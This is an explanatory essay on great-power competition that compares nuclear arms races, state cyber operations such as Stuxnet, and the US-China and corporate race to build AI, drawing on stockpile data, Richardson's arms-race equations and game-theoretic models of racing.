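# From nuclear arms races to cyberwarfare and AI competition between states and companies

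## Nuclear, cyber and AI competition: who competes and over what

Great-power competition is the effort of rival states to gain military, economic or technological advantage over one another, usually short of open war. For about forty years after 1945, its main measure was the number of nuclear warheads that the United States and the Soviet Union each held. States now also spy on and sabotage one another through computer networks, and compete in artificial intelligence (AI), where the United States and China lead and private companies build nearly all the systems. Politicians and journalists often call all three contests arms races. Strictly, an arms race is a contest in which each rival builds up weapons largely in response to the other's build-up. The term's modern associations come from the nuclear contest, and it is far from clear that it fits competition in cyberspace or AI.

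### Nuclear weapons

The United States tested the first atomic bomb on 16 July 1945 and dropped two more on Hiroshima and Nagasaki less than a month later (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, *Fact Sheet*, 2020). The bombings killed about 200,000 people, according to HumanProgress, a website on long-run trends. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. By then the United States had about 200, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2005), and by 1953 both countries had hydrogen bombs, roughly a thousand times as powerful as the first atomic bombs.

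The American nuclear stockpile is unusually well documented because the government later declassified its numbers. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2024) lists 25,540 warheads in 1962 and a peak of 31,255 at the end of fiscal year 1967. The Soviet stockpile peaked almost two decades later, in 1986, at more than 40,700 warheads by the Carnegie Endowment's count. By then the American total had fallen to 23,317, so the two sides were not simply matching each other warhead for warhead. The world total also peaked in 1986, at about 70,300 including retired warheads waiting for dismantlement; HumanProgress gives a lower count of 64,449. Kristensen and Norris (2013) estimated in *Global nuclear weapons inventories, 1945–2013* that states had built more than 125,000 warheads since 1945. The United States accounted for 53 percent of them, the Soviet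 Union and Russia for 44 percent, and the seven other nuclear-armed states together for 3 percent.

Then the numbers fell, and fast. The American stockpile shrank from 21,392 in 1990 to 13,708 in 1992, and stood at 3,748 in September 2023. Officials like to credit recent treaties for reductions of this kind, but most of the worldwide decline happened in the 1990s, as Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2025), in *Status of World Nuclear Forces*, point out. Their running count for the Federation of American Scientists, since updated, gives these estimates for the beginning of 2026:

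| State | Military stockpile | Total, including retired warheads |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | 4,400 | 5,420 |
| United States | 3,700 | 5,042 |
| China | 620 | 620 |
| France | 290 | 370 |
| United Kingdom | 225 | 225 |
| India | 190 | 190 |
| Pakistan | 170 | 170 |
| Israel | 90 | 90 |
| North Korea | 60 | 60 |
| World | 9,745 | 12,187 |

About 4,012 of these warheads sit on missiles or at bases with operational launchers. Between 2,100 and 2,200 are on high alert, nearly all of them Russian or American, according to *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) yearbook.

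Governments own all nuclear weapons and pay for them out of taxes. Private firms take part only as contractors, and the work is slow. The United States and Russia have both kept their new intercontinental missile programmes despite long delays. The Sentinel, the next American land-based missile, is at least four years late and about 81 percent over its original cost projections, and Russia's Sarmat is more than eight years behind schedule.

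Analysts used to judge which state was ahead by counting weapons, but the answer depends on what they count. Kristensen and Korda estimate that in January 2026 China had more launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles than either Russia or the United States, but a warhead stockpile about a sixth the size of the American one. Numbers also matter less once a state has a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. That is enough for deterrence, which means preventing an action by threatening harm that outweighs its gain. Adding warheads to an arsenal that already has thousands does not obviously improve deterrence.

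### Cyber operations

A cyber operation uses computer networks to spy on, disrupt or damage another party's systems. Espionage is the most common kind. In 2015 the US government disclosed that intruders, whom American officials linked to China, had copied the personal records of more than 20 million people from its personnel office. That December, hackers disrupted Ukraine's electricity supply, cutting power to roughly 200,000 customers for several hours. Physical damage is rarer. The classic case is Stuxnet, malicious software discovered in 2010 that wrecked uranium centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel.

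The three kinds of operation start in much the same way. An intruder gets in, often through a vulnerability (a flaw in software or hardware that an attacker can use), and then tries to stay. An intruder who can read files can often also delete them or leave something behind to use later. A defender who finds a foreign intelligence service inside a power company's network therefore can't easily tell whether it came to spy or to prepare an attack.

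In cyberwarfare, states mostly build up knowledge of vulnerabilities that the software's maker has not yet found, access to networks that might matter in a crisis, and staff who can use the vulnerabilities to gain that access. Much of this is perishable, unlike a warhead, which keeps for decades. When the maker repairs a flaw, every tool that relied on it stops working against updated systems.

The main competitors in cyberwarfare are the intelligence services and armed forces of the United States, China and Russia, with Britain, Israel, Iran and North Korea also active. Contractors and criminal groups often work for them or alongside them. Secret budgets fund most attacks, while network owners, usually companies, hospitals or local authorities, pay for defence. Establishing who carried out an operation, known as attribution, can take months and may never convince everyone.

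Outsiders can hardly know who is ahead in cyberwarfare, because there is nothing for satellites to photograph. The operations that become public are mostly the ones that victims noticed, so a state with many known operations may be the most active or merely the most careless.

### Artificial intelligence

A current AI model is a very large mathematical function with billions or trillions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Developers set these numbers by training the model. First, the model predicts the next word, or part of a word, in a stretch of text, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly to make the right answer more likely. Over trillions of repetitions, the model gains a broad command of language, code and facts. Later, the model attempts tasks, such as repairing a faulty program, and the algorithm strengthens whatever behaviour scored well. Because developers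 don't program the resulting abilities by hand, they find out what a new model can do, useful or dangerous, largely by testing it afterwards.

Training an AI model and running it for millions of users both take a great deal of compute, the computing power supplied by specialised chips in data centres. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so a frontier model of two years ago is an ordinary model today. Some developers keep a model's weights, its trained parameters, on their own machines and sell access over the internet. Others publish open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify, and which the developer cannot take back. Companies also compete to supply the whole AI platform, a model plus the chips, cloud services and tools through which customers and governments use it.

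In late 2026 the leading American developers are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, followed by Meta and Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX. The best-known Chinese developers are DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI, Zhipu and ByteDance. American companies make the strongest models overall, while Chinese companies make the strongest open-weight models, which trail the frontier by some months. Europe has only a small role. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (2026), the historian Niall Ferguson describes France's Mistral as really the only European AI company and notes that its best model ranked 114th on one leaderboard in June 2026.

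Ferguson sees two races going on at once, one between the United States and China and one between a handful of companies ("perhaps just two—at most a dozen"). The second has no counterpart in nuclear history, since American firms never raced each other to build and sell the hydrogen bomb. AI development is also funded differently, by investors and customers, with governments as one customer among many. Ferguson's list of limits on the pace includes advanced chip factories, electricity, a few hundred elite engineers, and the ability of capital markets to finance up to $9 trillion of investment over five years, but deliberately omits American regulation.

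People disagree about what counts as being ahead in AI. James Lewis, writing for CEPA, a Washington think tank, objects to the phrase "AI arms race" partly for this reason. Battleships, missiles and bombs could be counted, he argues, but AI has so many statistics, from research spending to business adoption, that people can support any story by choosing among them. He also objects that AI is not a weapon but a software tool that firms build for profit, so revenue and market share are the best measures of success. The measurement objection is stronger. An American company ranks first for best model overall, but a Chinese company ranks first for best open-weight model, and it is not clear which of them a defence ministry should worry about. The claim that AI is not a weapon is weaker, since a general-purpose model that can find flaws in software is useful to an attacker whatever its maker intended.

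Some of those involved think the contest has a finishing line. They have in mind superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans at nearly all mental tasks, and on their view a lead of a few months at the right moment could be worth more than a lead of years now. (The term needs some care in official documents: since September 2026 the US government has used "super intelligence" as its word for AI in general.)

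### Nuclear competition after New START

Nuclear competition has continued alongside newer competition in cyber operations and AI. All nine nuclear-armed states continued to strengthen their arsenals in 2025. Kristensen and Korda estimate that the world had roughly 130 more usable warheads in January 2026 than a year earlier, though part of that increase reflects a revised estimate for Russia. The total number of warheads, including retired ones, is still falling only because Russia and the United States are dismantling warheads they retired long ago.

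New START, the last treaty limit on American and Russian nuclear forces, has also gone. Signed in 2010, it limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, and it expired in February 2026 with no successor. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) notes that this left the two countries without a bilateral limit for the first time in decades, and mentions a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while they talked. In late September the Kremlin's spokesman complained that negotiations on a replacement should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*). Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, attributes the failure to extend the treaty mainly to Russia's war in Ukraine and American worries about China's build-up.

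Those worries have a basis. *China's Nuclear Buildup* (Zhang, 2026) reports that China had about 290 warheads in 2019 and has about 620 now, and that it has built some 320 silos for intercontinental missiles since 2020. The Pentagon expects it to have more than 1,000 operational warheads by 2030. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) reports that on 6 July 2026 a Chinese submarine fired a missile more than 7,200 kilometres into the Pacific, the first full-range test of that model. Beijing insists that it "never has and never will engage in any nuclear arms race". Some in Washington think China is rushing to match the American arsenal. Zhang, working from Chinese-language sources, argues instead that China still wants a reliable ability to retaliate, as it long has, but now against a different adversary. On this account, China sized its old force against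 the Soviet Union, came to see the United States as its main adversary after 2011, and concluded that American missile defences and weapons aimed at its nuclear forces might leave it unable to retaliate. Even if Zhang is right, Beijing's denial is hard to accept at face value, because an arms race consists mostly of building weapons in response to a rival's forces.

Diplomacy has not kept up with nuclear competition. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, most states forgo nuclear weapons, while five recognised nuclear powers promise to work towards disarmament. The treaty is reviewed about every five years. The 2026 review conference ended in May without consensus, even though its chair had cut the draft text down to the treaty's most basic principles. In November the American, Chinese and Russian presidents met in Shenzhen and repeated that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought".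 They promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no date and announced no arms control talks, as The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reported. China still refuses three-way reductions, arguing that its arsenal is by far the smallest of the three.

Nuclear arsenals are also getting harder to count. The United States and Russia stopped publishing treaty data on their deployed forces in 2023, Britain no longer discloses its operational numbers, and France announced in early 2026 that it would stop too. Kristensen and Korda judge that AI now contributes to many of the systems states use to command and communicate with their nuclear forces, probably in supporting jobs such as predicting maintenance and running training simulators, with launch decisions left to people.

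### Two questions

Governments compare cyber and AI competition to the nuclear arms race because that is the one case in which rivals built catastrophic weapons for decades and avoided using them on each other. It also offers them existing tools, such as deterrence, export controls and treaties with numerical limits. Several differences are already clear, however. States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons but do not have one on AI, and warheads could, for a time, be counted. Perhaps most important, nuclear weapons serve their purpose without being launched, whereas intelligence services use cyber tools every day and AI companies make money by getting their models to as many users as possible.

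The other question is whether racing makes harm more likely. Racing dynamics are the pressure to move faster, and spend less on safety, because a rival may get there first. In a small example from May 2026, President Trump postponed an order setting up voluntary government reviews of powerful new models. He told reporters "We're leading China" and said he did not want to get in the way of that lead. A weaker version of the order followed in June. One postponed order is little evidence of whether anyone was less safe as a result. Answering that requires looking at two sorts of harm separately.

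An accident is harm that nobody intended, including harm from an AI system that acts against its developer's wishes. Misuse is harm that a person, group or state deliberately causes with a technology, whether or not the act is legal or just. It includes a state firing a nuclear weapon in wartime and a teenager doing damage with a stolen password. Some events involve both. In 2017 Russian military hackers released a destructive program, NotPetya, against Ukraine, and it also crippled companies around the world, including some Russian ones. The attack on Ukraine was misuse, but much of the other damage was quite possibly an accident. The distinction matters because the remedies differ. More testing before release helps prevent accidents but does much less against deliberate harm, where prevention depends on who can get the technology. A race could easily make one of these problems worse without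 affecting the other.

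## How rivals drive each other to build, and whether AI follows the nuclear pattern

A state can start an arms race without wanting one. Suppose it buys tanks purely to protect its border. Its neighbour sees the tanks but not the motive, and buys tanks too. The first state now faces a stronger neighbour, so it has a reason to buy more. This is called the security dilemma. The steps one state takes to make itself safer make its rival less safe, and the rival responds. John Herz coined the term in 1950, and most later writers rely on Robert Jervis's account in *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (1978).

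Jervis argued that the security dilemma can be mild or severe, depending in large part on the offence-defence balance, meaning how easy attacking is compared with defending, given the technology of the time. When defending is easier, a state can protect itself for less than its neighbour must spend to threaten it, and the build-up tends to slow down and stop. It also matters whether neighbours can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. Fixed fortifications, unlike tanks, can't be used to invade. The worst case is a technology that favours attackers and looks the same whatever its owner intends. AI has at least the second of these features, because a model that finds flaws in software helps both the people who repair them and the people who exploit them, and a rival photographing a data centre can't see which group is using it.

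### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist and pacifist who also pioneered mathematical weather forecasting, had turned this spiral into a pair of equations between the world wars:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

Here x is the first country's stock of arms and y is the second's, in any unit, and dx/dt is how fast x grows. The term ky stands for fear. The more arms the rival has, the faster the country builds, and k measures how strongly it reacts. The term −ax stands for fatigue, because the expense of a large arsenal makes further building harder to afford. Richardson called g grievance, the push to arm that would remain even if the rival had no arms, whether from an old quarrel or from ambition. In the second equation, l, b and h correspond to k, a and g for the other country.

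If two identical countries with a = b = 0.4 and g = h = 1 start with no arms and react mildly to each other (k = l = 0.2), their arms grow until 0.2x − 0.4x + 1 = 0, so both settle at 5. If they had started above 5, they would have come down to it. If they react more strongly (k = l = 0.5), growth becomes 0.1x + 1, which is never zero, and the build-up keeps getting faster.

| Years from the start | Each side's arms, k = l = 0.2 | Each side's arms, k = l = 0.5 |
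|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 3.2 | 6.5 |
| 10 | 4.3 | 17.2 |
| 20 | 4.9 | 63.9 |
| 30 | 5.0 | 190.9 |

A build-up settles only if a times b is greater than k times l. Close to that boundary, small changes in fear greatly change the level at which it settles. The two countries settle at 10 when k and l are both 0.3, at 20 when both are 0.35, and at 100 when both are 0.39. Grievances affect the level at which a stable pair settles, but not whether the pair is stable.

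Richardson wrote that his equations describe "what people would do if they did not stop to think". They fit the Cold War badly, at least when arms are counted in warheads. When the American stockpile peaked in 1967, it was neither growing nor shrinking, so the terms on the right-hand side of its equation must have cancelled out. Over the next two decades the Soviet stockpile grew enormously, which raises ky, and the American one shrank, which reduces ax. Both changes should have made the American stockpile grow again, but it kept falling. This is partly because Washington was retiring thousands of short-range and air-defence weapons while it improved its long-range missiles, so warheads may be the wrong unit. Choosing the right unit is still a large part of the problem, and governments have to choose one before they know how the contest turns out.

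### The missile gap

The equations also assume that each side knows what the other has, but in the late 1950s the United States did not know how many missiles the Soviet Union had. The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first satellite, that October. American intelligence estimated in 1958 that the Soviet Union could have 100 such missiles one year after fielding its first, and 500 within two or three years. By early 1960 it had lowered its forecast for mid-1961 to between 140 and 200. Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and John F. Kennedy campaigned for president on the "missile gap". The US Air Force, which would operate most of the missiles built to close the gap, generally gave the highest estimates of Soviet missile numbers.

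American satellites began returning film in August 1960. In September 1961, with much better coverage of the likely sites, the intelligence agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 Soviet launchers. The true number was probably about four at the main operational base. The first Soviet missile was so cumbersome that Moscow fielded only a handful while it waited for a better design.

By then the United States had several dozen Atlas intercontinental missiles and its first Polaris submarines, each with 16 missiles. In March 1961 Kennedy had asked Congress to speed up Polaris and to double production capacity for the newer Minuteman missile. The programmes eventually reached 1,000 Minutemen and 41 submarines. The whole warhead stockpile grew from about 5,500 in 1957 to about 22,200 in 1961, but the missile gap doesn't explain most of that growth, since the government had ordered the factories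 years earlier and many of the weapons were bombs or short-range arms. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, said in 1967 that with better information about Soviet plans the country would not have needed so large an arsenal.

So the Americans were responding to a forecast. The y in their Richardson equation was the arsenal they believed the Soviet Union would have, and a wrong belief drove the build-up as much as a right one would have. In October 1961 the US government announced that it was far ahead, which left Soviet leaders with a real gap to close. By about 1970 they had more intercontinental missiles than the United States, though they may well have built many of them anyway. Intelligence agencies sometimes underestimate a rival too. In July 1949 the CIA thought the first Soviet atomic test would most likely come in 1953, but it took place eight weeks after that estimate.

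### What to count in AI

Missile launchers were a useful measure of a rival's nuclear strength because they stayed in one place, showed up in photographs and fired roughly one missile each. AI has no equivalent measure. Chips and data centres come closest because they are physical and hard to hide, but they measure what goes into AI development, and two laboratories with the same chips can produce models of very different ability. Scores on standard tests, known as benchmarks, measure ability more directly, but they cover only the models that developers let outsiders test, and the strongest model may be one that nobody outside the company has used. Even an accurate score doesn't show how many copies of the model its owner can run at once.

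Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, add that the tests are imprecise and often inaccurate. They worry that two governments could therefore each conclude that they are ahead and enter a confrontation expecting to win.

A foreign intelligence service has to judge how fast an AI developer is improving without interviewing its staff, and the judgement is hard even with that access. METR, a non-profit group that evaluates AI models, had staff working at Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October 2026. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test scores, compute and the company's own use of AI. They wanted to know how much faster Anthropic's models were improving than between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*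 (2026) reports a central estimate of 1.9 times as fast, based on a combined index of benchmarks. Other reasonable analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9 times. Including models from all developers lowered the figure to 1.4, perhaps because the index had understated Anthropic's older models or because rivals tune their models more closely to the tests.

A "model gap" is possible, though not inevitable, because nobody can check the forecast and some people have an interest in a high number. Rendall and colleagues point out that much of the lobbying about a Chinese threat comes from the technology industry, and they compare it with earlier cases in which groups with privileged information exaggerated foreign dangers.

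### Is it an arms race?

Scholars who use nuclear history to draw lessons for governing AI tend to agree that AI competition as a whole is not an arms race, according to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works. Their main reason is that AI, like electricity, is a general-purpose technology with uses across the whole economy. Several prefer the term "technology race". Many accept that an arms race in military uses of AI could take place within the wider contest. One study in the review compares the contest as a whole to the space race, in which both superpowers spent heavily for prestige.

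The general-purpose objection is sound, mainly as a point about motive. Under the strict definition, each side in an arms race builds largely because the other does. A company that trains a model because customers will pay for it would do so without any rival abroad, so in Richardson's terms g is large and k may be small. A government could then mistake a rival's soaring investment, which mostly reflects ordinary commerce, for a response to its own. This is a reason to use the term "arms race" carefully, but it doesn't show that k is zero, and k could rise.

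Hatz also argues that the nuclear comparison can be worth making even where it fails. Concepts from nuclear history, such as the security dilemma, help describe how the AI contest differs, and it is useful to learn that a successful nuclear policy would not work for AI.

Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, also object to the word "race", because they argue that AI has no finish line. The space race ended with a Moon landing, but military and economic competition in AI will continue whoever is ahead this year. They also think that calling this competition a race helps create a security dilemma. A government that believes it is in a race speeds up, and its investment then looks aggressive to its rival.

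### When going fast harms the winner

Even if the contest has a prize, racing for it may not make sense. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) uses deliberately simple games to separate the cases where racing makes sense from those where it doesn't. Two players, A and B, each decide whether to build. A player who builds loses 1 unit. If only one player builds, that player also takes 10 units from the other. Each cell below gives A's result first and then B's.

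| A race worth winning | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 0, 0 | −10, 9 |
| **A builds** | 9, −10 | −1, −1 |

Suppose two rivals, A and B, are each deciding whether to build a weapon. A does better by building whether B builds (−1 instead of −10) or not (9 instead of 0). The same is true for B, so both build and each gets −1, though each would have got 0 if neither had built. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and it is the usual model of an arms race.

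Now suppose that if anyone builds the machine, there is a 50 percent chance that it destroys everything and each player loses 10. Otherwise, the first game's rules apply.

| A race that may ruin both | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 0, 0 | −10, −1 |
| **A builds** | −1, −10 | −6, −6 |

A player who builds alone wins the race but can now expect to lose 1 unit, so if B holds back, A does best to hold back too. If B builds, A still prefers to build, since −6 is better than −10. Both players building and both holding back are therefore stable outcomes, and which one they reach depends on what each expects the other to do. If ruin were certain, building would be foolish whatever the rival did. Grace calls that game the suicide race.

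With the same numbers, building alone is worthwhile only if the chance of ruin is below 45 percent, while building in reply to a rival is worthwhile as long as it is below 90 percent. These thresholds depend heavily on how bad ruin is. If ruin means a loss of 100 units instead of 10, the first threshold drops to about 8 percent. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 forum post, derives the general rule. For example, if losing control of AI would be nine times as bad as winning would be good, a mutual pause becomes stable once the chance of losing control passes 10 percent. The post notes that Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk have both publicly put the risk at 10 percent or more.

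Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, call this second kind of game a trust dilemma and apply it to superintelligence. They argue that the assumptions that make a race attractive also make it dangerous. If the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and states put survival first, then a race raises the risks of great-power war, loss of control of the AI, and a concentration of power at home so great that liberal democracy collapses. Cooperating is then in each state's interest, provided it can trust the other. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, likewise argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

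The weak point is that nobody knows the chance of ruin, so the two sides may face different incentives. Suppose ruin means a loss of 100 units, and Washington puts the risk at 20 percent while Beijing puts it at 2 percent. Washington would hold back if it expected Beijing to. But Beijing would build regardless, and Washington, knowing this, would build as well. A low estimate on one side is enough to prevent the better outcome, in which both hold back, and that side could just as easily be Washington.

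The competing states and companies are also made up of people who want different things, so a race can be worth running for some of those people but not for their country. In a 2023 article for Time, Grace noted that whether Meta beats Microsoft may matter little to most of us but matters a great deal to researchers and investors chasing fame and fortune.

The fact that everybody is racing therefore does not show that racing is a good idea. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, imagines several cities, each hurrying to drag a wooden horse through its own gates before its enemies can bring in theirs. The horses may hold treasure or soldiers, and a city cannot tell which from how hard its neighbours are pulling.

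### The winner-takes-all argument

Supporters of racing reply that the prize is unlike any other. Their case usually concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI at least as capable as the best humans at every kind of mental work, because they expect superintelligence to follow it. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) reconstructs the argument as four claims before criticizing it: AGI is feasible soon; whoever controls it first will gain a decisive strategic advantage; a nation's safety and prosperity depend on who gets that advantage; and someone else is racing for it, or soon will be. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead big enough to dominate the world completely. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, made the best-known version of the case in a 2024 essay, adding that a healthy lead would let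 the United States slow down at the critical moment and spend the time on safety.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt the decisive advantage most of all. Racing makes sense if reaching some level of AI capability lets one side dominate everyone a level below. It is at least as plausible, they argue, that domination needs a gap of many levels, say level 30 against level 15, which is hard to open. A rival can steal the leader's weights, since AI companies can't yet keep out a determined state. It can also sabotage the leader or use distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another to copy much of its ability. If one side did pull far ahead because its AI was rapidly improving itself, the people in charge might lose control of it, and then no country would hold the advantage.

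Recent models support Arbel and Tokson's argument that AI advances leak to rivals. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, the first prominent model that works through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI kept its methods secret, but competitors could see from the release that the approach worked, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had a comparable model four months later. Arbel and Tokson conclude that a leader who accelerates tends to make its rivals accelerate too. They concede two exceptions, stealth aircraft and the machines that print the most advanced chips, where leads have lasted for decades because they rest on factories and know-how that outsiders can't download. AI depends on those chips, so part of an AI lead could also last.

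Even a large lead may not let a country dominate its rivals. Mateusz, in a 2025 essay for the research group Convergence Analysis, points out that the United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq and still couldn't impose its will. The comparison is imperfect, because those wars were about governing a hostile country and Aschenbrenner was writing about disarming one. But disarming China would mean neutralising its nuclear weapons, and many of the systems that control them are not connected to any network an AI could attack.

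Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum summarise their case in a payoff table. In the version that represents the case for racing, each side gets 4 points for racing alone, 3 if neither races, 2 if both do and 0 if only its rival races. They cut the value of a mutual race to 1 because of its dangers, and of racing alone to 3 because they doubt it would bring a decisive advantage. They say racing is then no longer the dominant strategy. That is strictly right, but on these numbers a state still never does worse by racing, since it ties if the rival holds back and gains a point if the rival races. They leave out the possibility that extinction is far worse than being dominated, which would shift the payoffs against racing. Their conclusion therefore rests on a different claim, that a rival is much less likely to race if you don't, which would make the 3 points for mutual restraint achievable. They decline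 to say what a state should do if its rival will race regardless.

### When AI speeds up AI research

The best reason to think a small lead could become a large one is that AI now does some of the work of building AI. Suppose one developer is six months behind another on the same path, and that models at a certain level of ability double the speed of research. The leader reaches that level first and makes a year's worth of progress, at the old speed, in the six months before the follower reaches it. The follower then speeds up too and stays six months behind, but that gap now represents twice as much progress as before. If AI made research ten times faster, the gap would represent five years of progress at the old speed.

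Something like the twofold case may already be happening. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR settled on roughly a doubling for well-specified tasks, though it would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. METR's rough guess is that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the acceleration. It found no bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which build better ones again.)

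Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers. In a companion review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low. METR also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

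The jobs that AI still does badly limit any further speedup in research. If AI did half of all the work instantly and people did the other half at their old speed, research would go only twice as fast.

In May 2026, Arbel and Tokson doubted that AI self-improvement would give anyone a lasting lead, because returns usually diminish and hardware and electricity run short. The autumn's evidence weakens the argument about diminishing returns. But a doubling is still far from an explosion, and a follower that can copy the leader's methods also gets much of the benefit. How long a lead lasts probably depends on whether secrets leak more slowly than research speeds up, which nobody has measured.

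Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called on AI companies to slow down voluntarily and on governments to make safety rules mandatory. He did so on the same September weekend that OpenAI described how it was using AI to speed up its own research. One would expect this from someone who thinks the second of Grace's games describes the real situation.

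### Is China racing to superintelligence?

The case for America to race to build AI depends heavily on the belief that China is racing too, and American officials talk as if that were settled. The government's 2025 AI Action Plan, titled "Winning the Race", makes global dominance its goal. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, has said of military AI that "speed wins" and that moving too slowly is a greater risk than imperfect alignment, meaning AI that does not quite act as its makers intend. President Trump has said, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme to build AGI modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. The journalist Garrison Lovely, cited by Mateusz, complained that the commission offered no evidence that Beijing was trying to do the same.

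Chinese official statements are ambitious in a different way. A 2017 national plan aimed to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 is mostly about adoption, and aims to have AI agents and AI-equipped devices in use across 90 percent of their potential market by 2030. Xi Jinping has spoken of the risk of losing control of AI. None of these statements declares a race for superintelligence.

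Rendall and colleagues conclude that China does not yet appear bent on a race to superintelligence. They see nothing like the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and they cite the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who holds that the story of such a Chinese race comes almost entirely from people associated with the United States. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum made a similar case in 2025, noting that many of the best models were open-weight and that researchers still moved between countries. The United States has also allowed sales to China of Nvidia's H200, a powerful AI chip, under certain conditions, which is inconsistent with a race to world domination.

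Some evidence points the other way. In September 2025 Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, named artificial superintelligence as his company's long-term goal. Alibaba does not speak for the Chinese government, but the government has considerable power over Chinese companies and could adopt the goal quickly. Public silence also proves little. When Truman told Stalin in July 1945 that the United States had a new weapon of unusual force, Stalin showed almost no interest, although Soviet physicists had been working on a bomb for more than two years.

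Rendall and colleagues probably have the stronger argument about the present. China is competing hard to build AI and spread it through its economy, but there is little public evidence that its government is racing for superintelligence. It is much less certain that this will last, particularly if American officials keep describing AI as a race and American models keep improving faster. Open-weight releases are one of the few things outsiders can watch. If the leading Chinese laboratories stopped publishing their best models, the reason might be commercial, but the change would also be among the first visible signs that Beijing had begun to treat the models as strategic assets.

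## Cyber operations as an instrument of state rivalry

Most of the work behind a cyber operation is hidden from outsiders, because the operation usually fails once the victim notices it. AI development is more visible, since outsiders can at least see which models a company publishes.

### Getting in, staying in and doing damage

A state's hackers first need a way into a network. The expensive way is a zero-day, a vulnerability that the software's maker doesn't know about and so hasn't fixed. Brokers have offered several million dollars for a single method of breaking into an up-to-date phone. Most intruders don't need a zero-day. *NCSC annual review* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most successful attacks on British organisations in the year to August 2026 relied on known flaws, stolen passwords or tricking staff. The figures come from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the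 intelligence agency GCHQ.

Staying inside a network mostly takes labour. The hackers have to replace stolen passwords when they expire, cover their tracks and adjust whenever the victim changes its equipment, and a single technician who notices them can undo years of this work.

A spy who breaks into a network can copy files for as long as the access lasts. Breaking machinery is much harder, because the attackers have to understand one particular plant, which may take engineers and a copy of the equipment to practise on. The attack often works only once, since the victim will look for the cause of the damage.

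### Stuxnet

The makers of Stuxnet wanted to delay Iran's nuclear programme without bombing it. Iran was enriching uranium at Natanz in centrifuges, tall tubes that spin at very high speed. *A Fierce Domain*, a history of cyber conflict, describes Stuxnet as the centrepiece of a covert American campaign called Olympic Games. The New York Times reported in 2012 that the Americans and Israelis had rehearsed the attack on centrifuges of the same type, including some that Libya had handed over when it gave up its own nuclear programme.

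The control computers at Natanz had no internet connection, so Stuxnet probably arrived on a USB stick. It copied itself from one Windows computer to the next, but attacked only equipment that matched the Iranian plant's. At Natanz, it changed the speed of the centrifuges while the operators' screens showed recordings of normal readings.

Centrifuges at Natanz broke at unusually high rates in late 2009 and 2010 (Van Dine, 2017). The usual estimate is that Iran had to replace about 1,000 of almost 9,000, but it did so quickly, and its output of enriched uranium still rose in 2010. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant* concludes that Stuxnet failed if it was meant to destroy all the centrifuges, but may have worked for a while if it was meant to break a limited number without detection. The damage is also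 uncertain. Langner's *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2017) calls Stuxnet a turning point in military history, but notes that nobody has published how many of the plant's controllers it infected.

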